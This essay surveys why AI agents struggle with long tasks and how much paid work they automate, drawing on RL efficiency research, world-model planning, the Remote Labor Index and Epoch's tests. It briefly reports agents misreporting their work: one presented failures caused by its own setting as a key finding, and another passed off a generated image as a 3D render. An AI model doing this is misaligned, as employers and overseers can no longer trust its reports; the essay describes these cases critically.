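The last column shows that an agent that already succeeds 99% of the time learns as slowly as one that nearly always fails. This is a problem for employers as well as developers, because the agent still needs to improve before anyone will let it work unsupervised.

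Ord compared this with pretraining in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token gives the model about three bits of information to learn from. In RL, a model may write a million tokens on a task that would take a person an hour or two before it receives a single bit. He concluded that RL supplies between a thousandth and a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing. He also cites Steve Newman's point that a model practising on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that writing a long attempt takes much more computing time than reading a text of the same length, as a model does in pretraining.

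Ord's second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's results to estimate how much models gain from additional RL training. It estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much computing power for RL to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times as long in use. Ord expected such increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this estimate are thin, and that RL training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. It adds that RL can make a model capable of tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of thinking.

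The arithmetic in the first essay is right, but the amount of ability a model gains from each bit of information varies. If pretraining has already given a model a thousand ways to organise a project, ten bits are enough to identify the best one. Ord warns that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, is of little use.

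He guessed that reasoning models had improved so much on so little information because RL teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at one Atari game, but training on it usually made them worse at another. If that pattern holds, agents will improve at whatever developers train them on, and less at everything else. An AI system would then need separate training for each occupation, which is slow and expensive but doesn't require a new idea. The large gap between the newest models' scores in mathematics and in operating ordinary software fits this prediction. Their progress at the card game Earthborne Rangers fits it less well, since the game is so obscure that hardly any developer would have trained a model on it.

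Aschenbrenner also made the related argument that human text contains few examples of long-term work for a model to imitate. People publish the finished report and leave out the months of false starts. Some sceptics add that people don't learn persistence from text, because evolution gave them an instinct for pursuing distant goals. These arguments are a good reason to expect pretraining alone to fall short. They apply less to practice, because an agent that finishes a long task leaves a complete record of how it did so, and developers can train the next model on that record.

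### Scoring the steps

An agent can learn more from each attempt if it gets credit for partial progress, but the obvious ways of giving that credit can reward bad moves. In the Blocksworld example, rewarding each part of the goal separately would give an agent credit for stacking B on C straight away, which traps A.

Fu, Frans and colleagues note in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) that simple schemes for rewarding progress often lead to a worse final strategy. Their method divides an attempt into segments and uses one worked solution per task to judge how far each segment got. On extremely hard mathematics problems, training with only a final score made no progress, while training with a score for each segment did. The method relies on worked solutions, which exist for mathematics problems but not for tasks such as keeping a particular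 shop in profit.

Other methods do without one. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-estimates the value of each step once the outcome of the attempt is known. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model writes a summary whenever its context fills up, and cites certain turns as critical. Training then compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, and gives extra weight to those that seem to have helped. This method beat the strongest earlier methods on difficult search and research tasks.

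*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for individual steps, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's response was. The method achieved the best average success rates on simulated household chores and web shopping, but with models of only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

These methods all keep the basic design of language models, and their gains suggest that feedback is scarce partly because developers don't make full use of the results they already have. It is unclear how much the methods would help the largest models on week-long tasks, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their models.

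### From short tasks to long ones

Developers can also begin with tasks short enough for the model to succeed often, then make them longer. The method depends on skill from shorter tasks carrying over to longer ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested this by joining school mathematics problems into chains, so that each answer became a number in the next problem. Here is one of their chains, slightly shortened:

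1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. How much does she earn?
2. A wallet costs ten times that amount. Betty has half the money. She gets $15 from her parents and double that from her grandparents. How much is she still short?
3. James writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends, twice a week. How many pages does he write in a year?

The answers are 10, 5 and 1,040. Only the last one counts towards the score, so a slip anywhere loses everything.

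They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. For comparison, they trained other copies only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths, with the same amount of computing power. The table gives the share of new chains that each version solved:

| Training | Chains of 2 | Chains of 3 | Chains of 4 | Chains of 5 |
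|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mixture | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Lengthened in stages | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Practice on single problems hardly helped with chains. The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems, so if accuracy per step were all that mattered, it should have solved about 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved half that many. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long problems require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, which short problems don't teach. Part of the gap may also arise because passing answers along can produce awkward numbers that make the later problems harder.

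Lengthening the chains in stages did teach these skills, and they carried over to some extent. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, success rose from under 1% to between 2% and 4%. On AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics contest, it rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Accuracy doubled to 47.1% in propositional logic but fell from 3.7% to 2.6% in geometry.

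If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so nearly all the training consists of failures. With 20 steps, about one attempt in a million succeeds. But if the model has already made the first nine steps reliable by practising shorter tasks, about half of its ten-step attempts succeed, and each result provides close to one bit of information. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length when training directly on long tasks, but only polynomially when training in stages. They assume that the model doesn't forget the earlier steps.

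The star-graph experiments, where models learned more from shorter puzzles than from longer ones, point the same way.

These experiments are far from showing that practice on day-long tasks prepares an agent for a six-month project, because they used small models and short exercises with exact answers. The best indirect evidence that it does is the rapid growth of METR's time horizon since early 2025. That growth may come partly from direct practice on long tasks and partly from skill carried over from shorter ones, but outsiders can't tell how much comes from each. Either way, the feedback shortage that Ord described in 2025 didn't stop agents from getting better at longer work.

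### LeCun's alternative

Besides objecting that errors accumulate, LeCun thinks an agent worthy of the name must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions, according to Huxiu. He thinks a system has to learn to do this by observing the world. He left Meta in late 2025, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, is staking $1.03 billion on this approach. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he was calling large language models a dead end.

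The design he favours is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Imagine a robot arm that has to open a drawer, with a cup standing in the way. A system of this kind would work as follows:

1. An encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, z, which represents the situation. It turns a picture of the goal, the open drawer, into another list, g.
2. A predictor takes z and a possible action, and predicts the next z. It trains on recordings of what happened after real actions. It doesn't try to predict the image itself, so it can ignore details such as flickering shadows.
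3. A planner tries out many sequences of actions inside the predictor, and looks for the one whose final predicted state is closest to the goal: minimise ‖z_final − g‖.
4. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again.

With a single level of planning, the arm would probably pull at the drawer and get stuck against the cup. Moving the cup aside doesn't make the scene look much more like the goal, and the planner can't predict far enough ahead for the benefit to appear. As plans get longer, prediction errors also build up, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

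LeCun therefore proposed a hierarchy, as *VJEPA* (2026) describes. A higher level predicts further ahead, in larger steps and with less detail. Its planner chooses a rough course to the goal. The first state on that course becomes the goal for the level below, which works out the individual movements.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, trained such a hierarchy in *H-JEPA* (2026) and tested it on a simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze. The lowest level represented the position of the ant's legs. The higher levels mostly left out the legs, which swing too fast to predict far ahead, and kept the ant's place in the maze, though nobody told the system which of these mattered. Planning with three levels raised success from 18% to 73% and took less computing power. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%.

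### What these systems can do so far

Adding levels has brought large gains on several robot tasks, both simulated and real:

| Test | One level | Several levels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ant in a maze | 18% | 73% |
| Real arm, picking up and placing a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real arm, picking up and placing a box | 0% | 60% |
| LIBERO-Long, simulated arm tasks with several stages | 11.6% | 50.7% |
| Real arm, six tasks including the blocked drawer | 20% | 53% |

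The cup and box results come from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which also offers the closest comparison with language models. It tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and written instructions and outputs robot movements. π0.5 succeeded in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box. With 50 trials each, the difference on the cup is too small to tell which system did better, but the hierarchical planner did clearly better on the box, after learning from about 1/77 as much data. The comparison isn't quite fair because the planner received a picture of the finished task, while π0.5 received only a sentence.

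The last two rows of the table come from He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*. They noticed that higher levels often set subgoals that the lower level can't reach. In their system, the higher level learns to predict where the lower-level planner will end up if it pursues a given subgoal. On the blocked drawer, the arm moved the cup first and succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, against 3 for the one-level planner. The researchers compared their system only with other world-model planners, so the results don't show whether it beats vision-language-action models.

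Nearly all of the improvement came from practice. Before practising, the new system scored 11.5% on LIBERO-Long, no better than one-level planning. It then needed about 10,000 practice episodes for each set of tasks. A system with a world model therefore still needs trial and error, but it may learn more from each trial because it records exactly where the arm ended up, which gives much more information than a pass or a fail.

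Other systems of this kind are also improving quickly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a rise from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, with planning 32 times as fast. But these systems remain fragile. When Zhang and colleagues moved to videos of real robots in many different rooms, their system at first learned to represent the room and ignore the robot, because a still room is the easiest thing to predict. Its plans were worthless until they added a training term that made it represent the effects of actions. They have not yet tested it controlling a real robot.

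"Long" tasks in this field are also much shorter than those given to language-model agents, which run a simulated business for a year. The system built by He and colleagues can reach goals about 179 control steps away with 50% success, which would take about three minutes even if each step lasted a full second. Each extra level multiplies the distance by about 1.9, so 13 more levels would in principle cover a working month, but the growth already slows at the higher levels. None of these studies tests a world-model planner on office work, so they offer no evidence yet that the design would remove what holds agents back there, though it may well prove better at tasks like moving cups.

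### Other designs, and the model a language model may already have

Other groups besides LeCun's are looking for a new design, including Sutton's Oak Lab and World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024. World Labs released a product called Atlas to developers in November 2026, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. Besides JEPA, Huxiu describes a second main approach to world models, which learns by reconstructing images down to the pixel. In the same Huxiu article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that "world model" has come to mean whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody has settled what such a model should contain.

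This vagueness makes it hard to say whether language models already have one. Huxiu cites a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests it had learned typical routes without learning the map. Mitchell says language models also make many mistakes about maps that users upload. Models showed a similar weakness in the Sokoban corridors, where they lost count of the squares.

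The opposing case is stronger than it was in 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for large puzzles with meaningless names and no tools, which is hard to do without some way of working out what each action changes. In ARC Prize's experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own world model of the maze game as a program. A world model that an agent writes, tests and corrects is arguably more useful than one hidden in its weights, as long as the situation is simple enough to program.

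Many jobs are difficult for reasons other than the physical world. A purchasing manager, for example, needs to predict how a supplier will react to a late payment, or whether the finance department will object to a contract. A system trained on video of robot arms learns little about this, while a language model has been trained on many accounts of such disputes. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for a warehouse worker or a plumber than for someone who works mainly through documents and messages.

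## Whole pieces of paid work done without help

In October 2025, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which directly tests agents' ability to do paid work. It uses 240 freelance projects that people have already done for money. For each project, an agent receives the client's brief and files, works alone, and hands in a result.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept those that were complete, reproducible and professionally done. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The median price was $200. The index left out physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

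The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives some examples. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. For another job, the client supplied only a recorded voiceover and asked for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

Three human reviewers compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's and vote on whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. If that figure dates from the launch, when only 2.5% of projects passed, it is weak evidence that the reviewers judged reliably, because two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about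 95% of the time.

Human professionals would also score below 100%, because a second professional given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first and so fail the test. It's unclear how often that would happen, but it means a score of 40% or 50% is closer to the human level than it looks.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The last column of this table converts each rate into projects.

| Agent or model | Reported in | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
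|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

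Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%, a figure that Import AI (2026) and others repeated. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that this score covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test. Even if the model had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

The set-up changed a lot between October and July. At the launch, agents could spend up to $30 on each project and worked either from a command line or by operating a computer screen. By July, the Center for AI Safety was running each model in its developer's own coding agent, with a tool for clicking and typing and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Agents could take up to 24 hours on each project and spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

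The organisers also added a critic, a second agent that opens the finished files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it passes or the money runs out. They found that agents overrate their own work and that the critic improved results.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better models, larger budgets and better scaffolding, but the scores don't show how much each contributed. The July scores are easier to compare with one another, although Fable 5's larger budget may have helped it. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average freelance price of $633.

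Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the November scores for all four models in one table. Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, which is below its maximum. If the four had similar set-ups, the jump from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions of Fable must come mostly from the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says this result alone is enough to show that the model can do important tasks that were previously impossible. That seems fair, since no earlier model had succeeded on much more than a fifth of the projects.

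Human reviewers are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which it tuned to match the 3.3% pass rate that human reviewers had given a group of earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the same order as people did.

The judge failed partly because inspecting such work takes the same software skills that the agents lack. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and passed off a picture from an image generator as a render of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the substitution. The critic in the July set-up is also a model, so it probably misses some of the same faults.

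### Longer projects were no harder

For the July results, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers. Surprisingly, the success rate of each of the three models stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

On RLI, the completion rate did not drop as projects got longer, whereas METR's time horizons would lead one to expect a steep drop. Suppose a model completes 16% of five-hour projects. Under Ord's original half-life model, it should complete 0.16¹⁰ of fifty-hour projects, or about one in 90 million. Under his later model, in which the risk of failure falls during the task (k = 0.6), it should complete about one in 1,500.

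Success depended on the kind of work. The models could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Other work that takes people hours took the models minutes, including some digital art and programming.

Part of the explanation is probably that tasks can take people many hours for different reasons. The steps of METR's long tasks depend on one another, but a freelance animator may spend 30 hours on a project simply because there are many frames to draw. A program can draw them all at once, so the project may not be long for an agent.

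GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects and Opus 4.8 only 20, so each length group contains few successes, and a moderate decline in the success rate on longer projects could go unnoticed. Long projects may also be more common in fields where models do well, in which case the success rate could fall with length within each field and still look flat overall.

Even so, this result suggests that length isn't the main obstacle to automating this kind of work. If agents failed because they lost track of what they were doing in long projects, they should have done much better on short ones, but they failed at most of those too.

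The pattern may not last. A model that can't produce a professional drawing fails at both a two-hour and a forty-hour drawing job, which hides any effect of length. As models learn the basic skills, more of the remaining failures could come from losing track of a large project. Fable 5.2's 99 successes would allow a much better test of whether length matters, but its overall score isn't enough to tell. It could have failed every project longer than the median and still scored 41.3% by passing 83% of the shorter ones.

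### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

RLI projects come with everything the worker needs, while staff jobs depend more on knowing how the employer likes things done. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried in February 2026 to get agents to do parts of his own job. He picked three tasks to cover the main weaknesses of AI, including long-horizon planning, and the agents failed all three.

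Epoch has since turned this into a regular test with five categories of staff work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision.

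An agent can meet 65% of requirements and still produce almost no acceptable work. If a piece of work has ten requirements and the agent meets each independently with probability q, the chance that it meets all ten, and so that the work is acceptable, is q¹⁰. This is about 1% when q is 65%, 35% when q is 90% and 90% when q is 99%. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally important, but the calculation helps explain how acceptance can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. By the same formula, Fable 5.1's score on RLI corresponds to meeting 84% of requirements and Fable 5.2's to 92%.

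The missing requirements also tend to be the hard ones. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment testing other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended before the model had given an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own settings had caused them.

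A competent researcher might make the first mistake. But a fifth of the runs came back empty, which strongly suggests a problem with the set-up, and the agent had all the information it needed to see that. The error is especially harmful to an employer because the report looks finished, and a reader has to know the subject well enough to doubt its false conclusion.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees.

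That sounds like less progress than RLI shows, partly because of how the test is designed. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the models will always appear to fail at nearly everything left. The number of removed tasks would then measure automation better than the score.

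### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to figures the company published in November, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

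As on RLI, the kind of work seems to matter a great deal. The low figure is a little surprising, since programming is supposed to be agents' best skill. Inference code probably has to be fast as well as correct, and it has to fit into a large private system that the agent has never seen.

Some of the agents' success on longer tasks comes from people steering them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The post also says that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two claims are compatible because interns also get help, but a researcher still has to monitor a task that needs intervention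 at the right moment.

For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. If the November estimates were made with a similar method, there is reason to be cautious about them, because RLI's AI judge more than doubled the scores of the newest models.

### GDPval and a harder rival

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, has become less useful for tracking the newest models. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. That leaves open whether the model meets the part of OpenAI's definition of AGI that concerns economically valuable work.

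Other companies' models still appear on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a judge compares the finished work. Opus 5.5 is ahead of Fable 5.2 there, according to Mowshowitz, although Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many RLI projects. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Anthropic's table shows Fable 5.2 meeting 66.1% of the listed requirements and Opus 5.5 meeting 61.2%, but Fable 5.2 does slightly worse when a judge compares their work directly. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday office work. Fable 5.2's extra ability on RLI therefore seems to make little difference for many ordinary tasks.

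In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They think AI's effects will be concentrated in fields where the best models are worth their price. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from eleven such fields, including chip design, law and finance.

GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The best score when the test came out in early November was 12%. Safety filters that block some biology and cybersecurity work lower these results. The tasks are also hard by design, and many in law and finance give no credit for partly correct answers. Low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether models can do an ordinary lawyer's or accountant's weekly work, but they do show that models still can't do most of the hardest professional work.

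### What goes wrong

Judging how much of this is due to planning requires looking at the failures. Scale Labs sorted the failed RLI projects from around the launch and found that 45.6% were of amateur quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies. The figures total more than 100% because some projects failed in several ways. These categories describe faults in the results, so the causes are partly guesswork, and newer models may fail in different proportions.

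**Use of software.** Corrupt files and GPT-5.5's misshapen bathroom are failures to use software well. A person who had planned the bathroom perfectly but didn't know how to use a 3D program would have produced something similar. Models are getting better at using software, but this can't be the whole difficulty. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scores 87.2% and Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, yet one of them completes half as many RLI projects as the other.

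**Perception.** Transcribing music requires hearing it accurately, and playtesting a game requires following what happens on the screen. Agents also need perception to check their own work, since an agent that can't see that an animation is jerky won't fix it. On one test of chart reading, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra scored 71% on the same test and 20.8% on RLI, so better perception isn't enough to do well on RLI.

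**Judgement** covers knowing what good work looks like and noticing when something is wrong. GPT-6 Astra's reading of its own setup error is a clear example. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style. The model produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The engagement ring Fable 5 modelled for RLI had crudely rounded prongs holding the stone.

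*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes such lapses well in a newer model. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously demanding 1941 literature course and make it enjoyable. The model built a website covering 35 major works. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors.

But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game in which the visitor had to ring bells. The model also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering Auden's own comments on them. It fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but found none of them itself. He isn't sure whether the cause was the model, his instructions or a difference in taste.

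**Planning.** Poor planning probably explains some of the inconsistent projects. In some, the design of a house changed from one picture to the next. An agent would avoid this if it planned to build a single 3D model first and make every picture from it. Poor planning of time and money might also explain the cut-off videos and missing files, but a tool that failed halfway would produce the same result.

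Poor planning therefore seems to be a smaller cause of failure in these tests than poor judgement or weak craft. Better planning would not have fixed the ugly chart, for example. But the tests understate the importance of planning, because a client or manager has already decided what the work is for, what the result should be and when it is finished. A person whose job includes those decisions has more planning to do than a freelancer with a clear brief.

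### Deciding what to do

Elicit distinguishes planning within a task from helping a person plan. An agent that finishes an RLI project, such as an advertisement, has planned its own steps, but its success doesn't show whether the client should have commissioned the work.

According to Elicit, models remain weak at that second kind of help. The essay's example is a drug company choosing between an aggressive trial design, which adapts as results come in, and a more conservative one. A model will discuss the options and sometimes question the user's framing. But it doesn't seem to have formed its own coherent understanding of the situation, and the user seldom feels that the conversation has fully worked through the problem.

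Elicit doubts that bigger models alone will fix this, because planning gives much slower feedback than programming. It suggests building tools specifically for planning. One model could simulate many ways a trial might unfold, with different rates of enrolment and dropout and different results from competitors, and another could look for where the plan fails. Elicit sells research tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about feedback doesn't depend on that.

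OpenAI's data fit the distinction. In its September post, the company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens, though agent use had grown in every phase since January. This is weak evidence about what agents can do, since choosing a project takes far fewer words than programming it. But it suggests that researchers still made most of those choices themselves, and OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

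The strongest counterexample is another of Mollick's experiments. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were about to fund. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties, wrote the first issues, and proposed prices and a marketing plan.

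Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this from a team of business students at the end of a semester. But he thought the model assumed some ongoing operations that it hadn't yet set up, and he doubted it could handle all the sales and marketing alone. The model estimated a 20 to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped at a demonstration version because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them poor value.

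## From finished tasks to replaced workers

An agent that passed every project on the Remote Labor Index still might not be able to do anyone's job. A company's accountant, for example, knows that one customer always pays late in August, asks a colleague about an invoice that makes no sense, and has to answer for the figures if the tax office queries them. The economist J.C. Punongbayan draws this distinction between tasks and jobs in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). He writes that software that helps with a customer's call doesn't necessarily replace the employee responsible for solving the customer's problem.

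An AI system that took over the accounts job as it stands would also have to do this surrounding work, some of which involves thinking months ahead. But an employer can also cut jobs by automating the rest of the job and dividing the surrounding work among fewer people.

### The step that remains

Suppose a clerk handles insurance claims in ten steps of six minutes each, finishing one claim an hour. AI then takes over the first nine steps and does them instantly. The clerk does only the tenth, deciding whether to pay, and can finish ten claims an hour. Making the AI better at its nine steps would not raise that rate, because every claim still needs six minutes of the clerk's time.

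If AI takes over a share s of the working time, output per person can rise to at most 1 / (1 − s) times its old level:

| Share of working time automated | Most that output per person can rise to |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times |
| Half | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The remaining step may also get longer. If a clerk has to spend another six minutes reading through the AI's work before approving each payment, the clerk handles five claims an hour instead of ten.

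Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks software engineering is in this position. In his keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he divides the work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it. He estimates that the middle layer was only about a third of the work to begin with, so instant, free coding would raise output by half at most. He also thinks the other two layers are growing.

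### Writing code and releasing software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of AI's help with coding reaches the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

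| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage closer to the user. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and 0.25 is low. If A is AI's output, H is human effort and both count equally (a simplification), output at one stage is

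Y = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

When A and H are both 1, Y is 1. Increasing A to 2.8 raises Y to 1.24, and an infinite A would raise it only to 1.26.

They also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps had increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

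The study didn't measure employment. If demand for software stayed the same, a 30% rise in releases would let about 77 developers do the work of 100. That would be a substantial cut, and it wouldn't require an agent that can run a software project by itself. But if cheaper software led customers to want 30% more of it, no jobs would have to be cut. The data also come mostly from public projects and leave out the software that companies write for their own use.

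*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for the tools without a spending limit. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

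The company reached its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use hadn't changed. By this estimate, output rose by about 12% at first and reached roughly 1.5 times its old level as developers used the tools more. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so AI may or may not have caused it. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

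This company doesn't seem to have replaced its developers. Its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting them, some of them perhaps managers who had gone back to coding. But the way it checked code changed. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

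So the tenth step in the claims example isn't fixed either. An insurer could decide that claims under $500 no longer need a clerk, much as this company decided that some code no longer needed a human reader. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is some evidence that the company's decision did no harm, though this measure would miss faults that take years to show. Other organisations may be doing the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that human review generally decreased as signs of automation increased. However, the gap between AI-assisted and other code disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

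### What would happen without the people

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes judging automation by how much output an industry would lose if all the people in it stopped working. Cotra notes that in every major industry so far, the loss would have been 100%. Modern farming depends on its machines, for example, but they would stand idle without farmers.

An industry reaches what she calls adequacy when its machines could produce something without people, even if slowly and badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, even if people are still better at many important tasks. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner only hinders a chess program.

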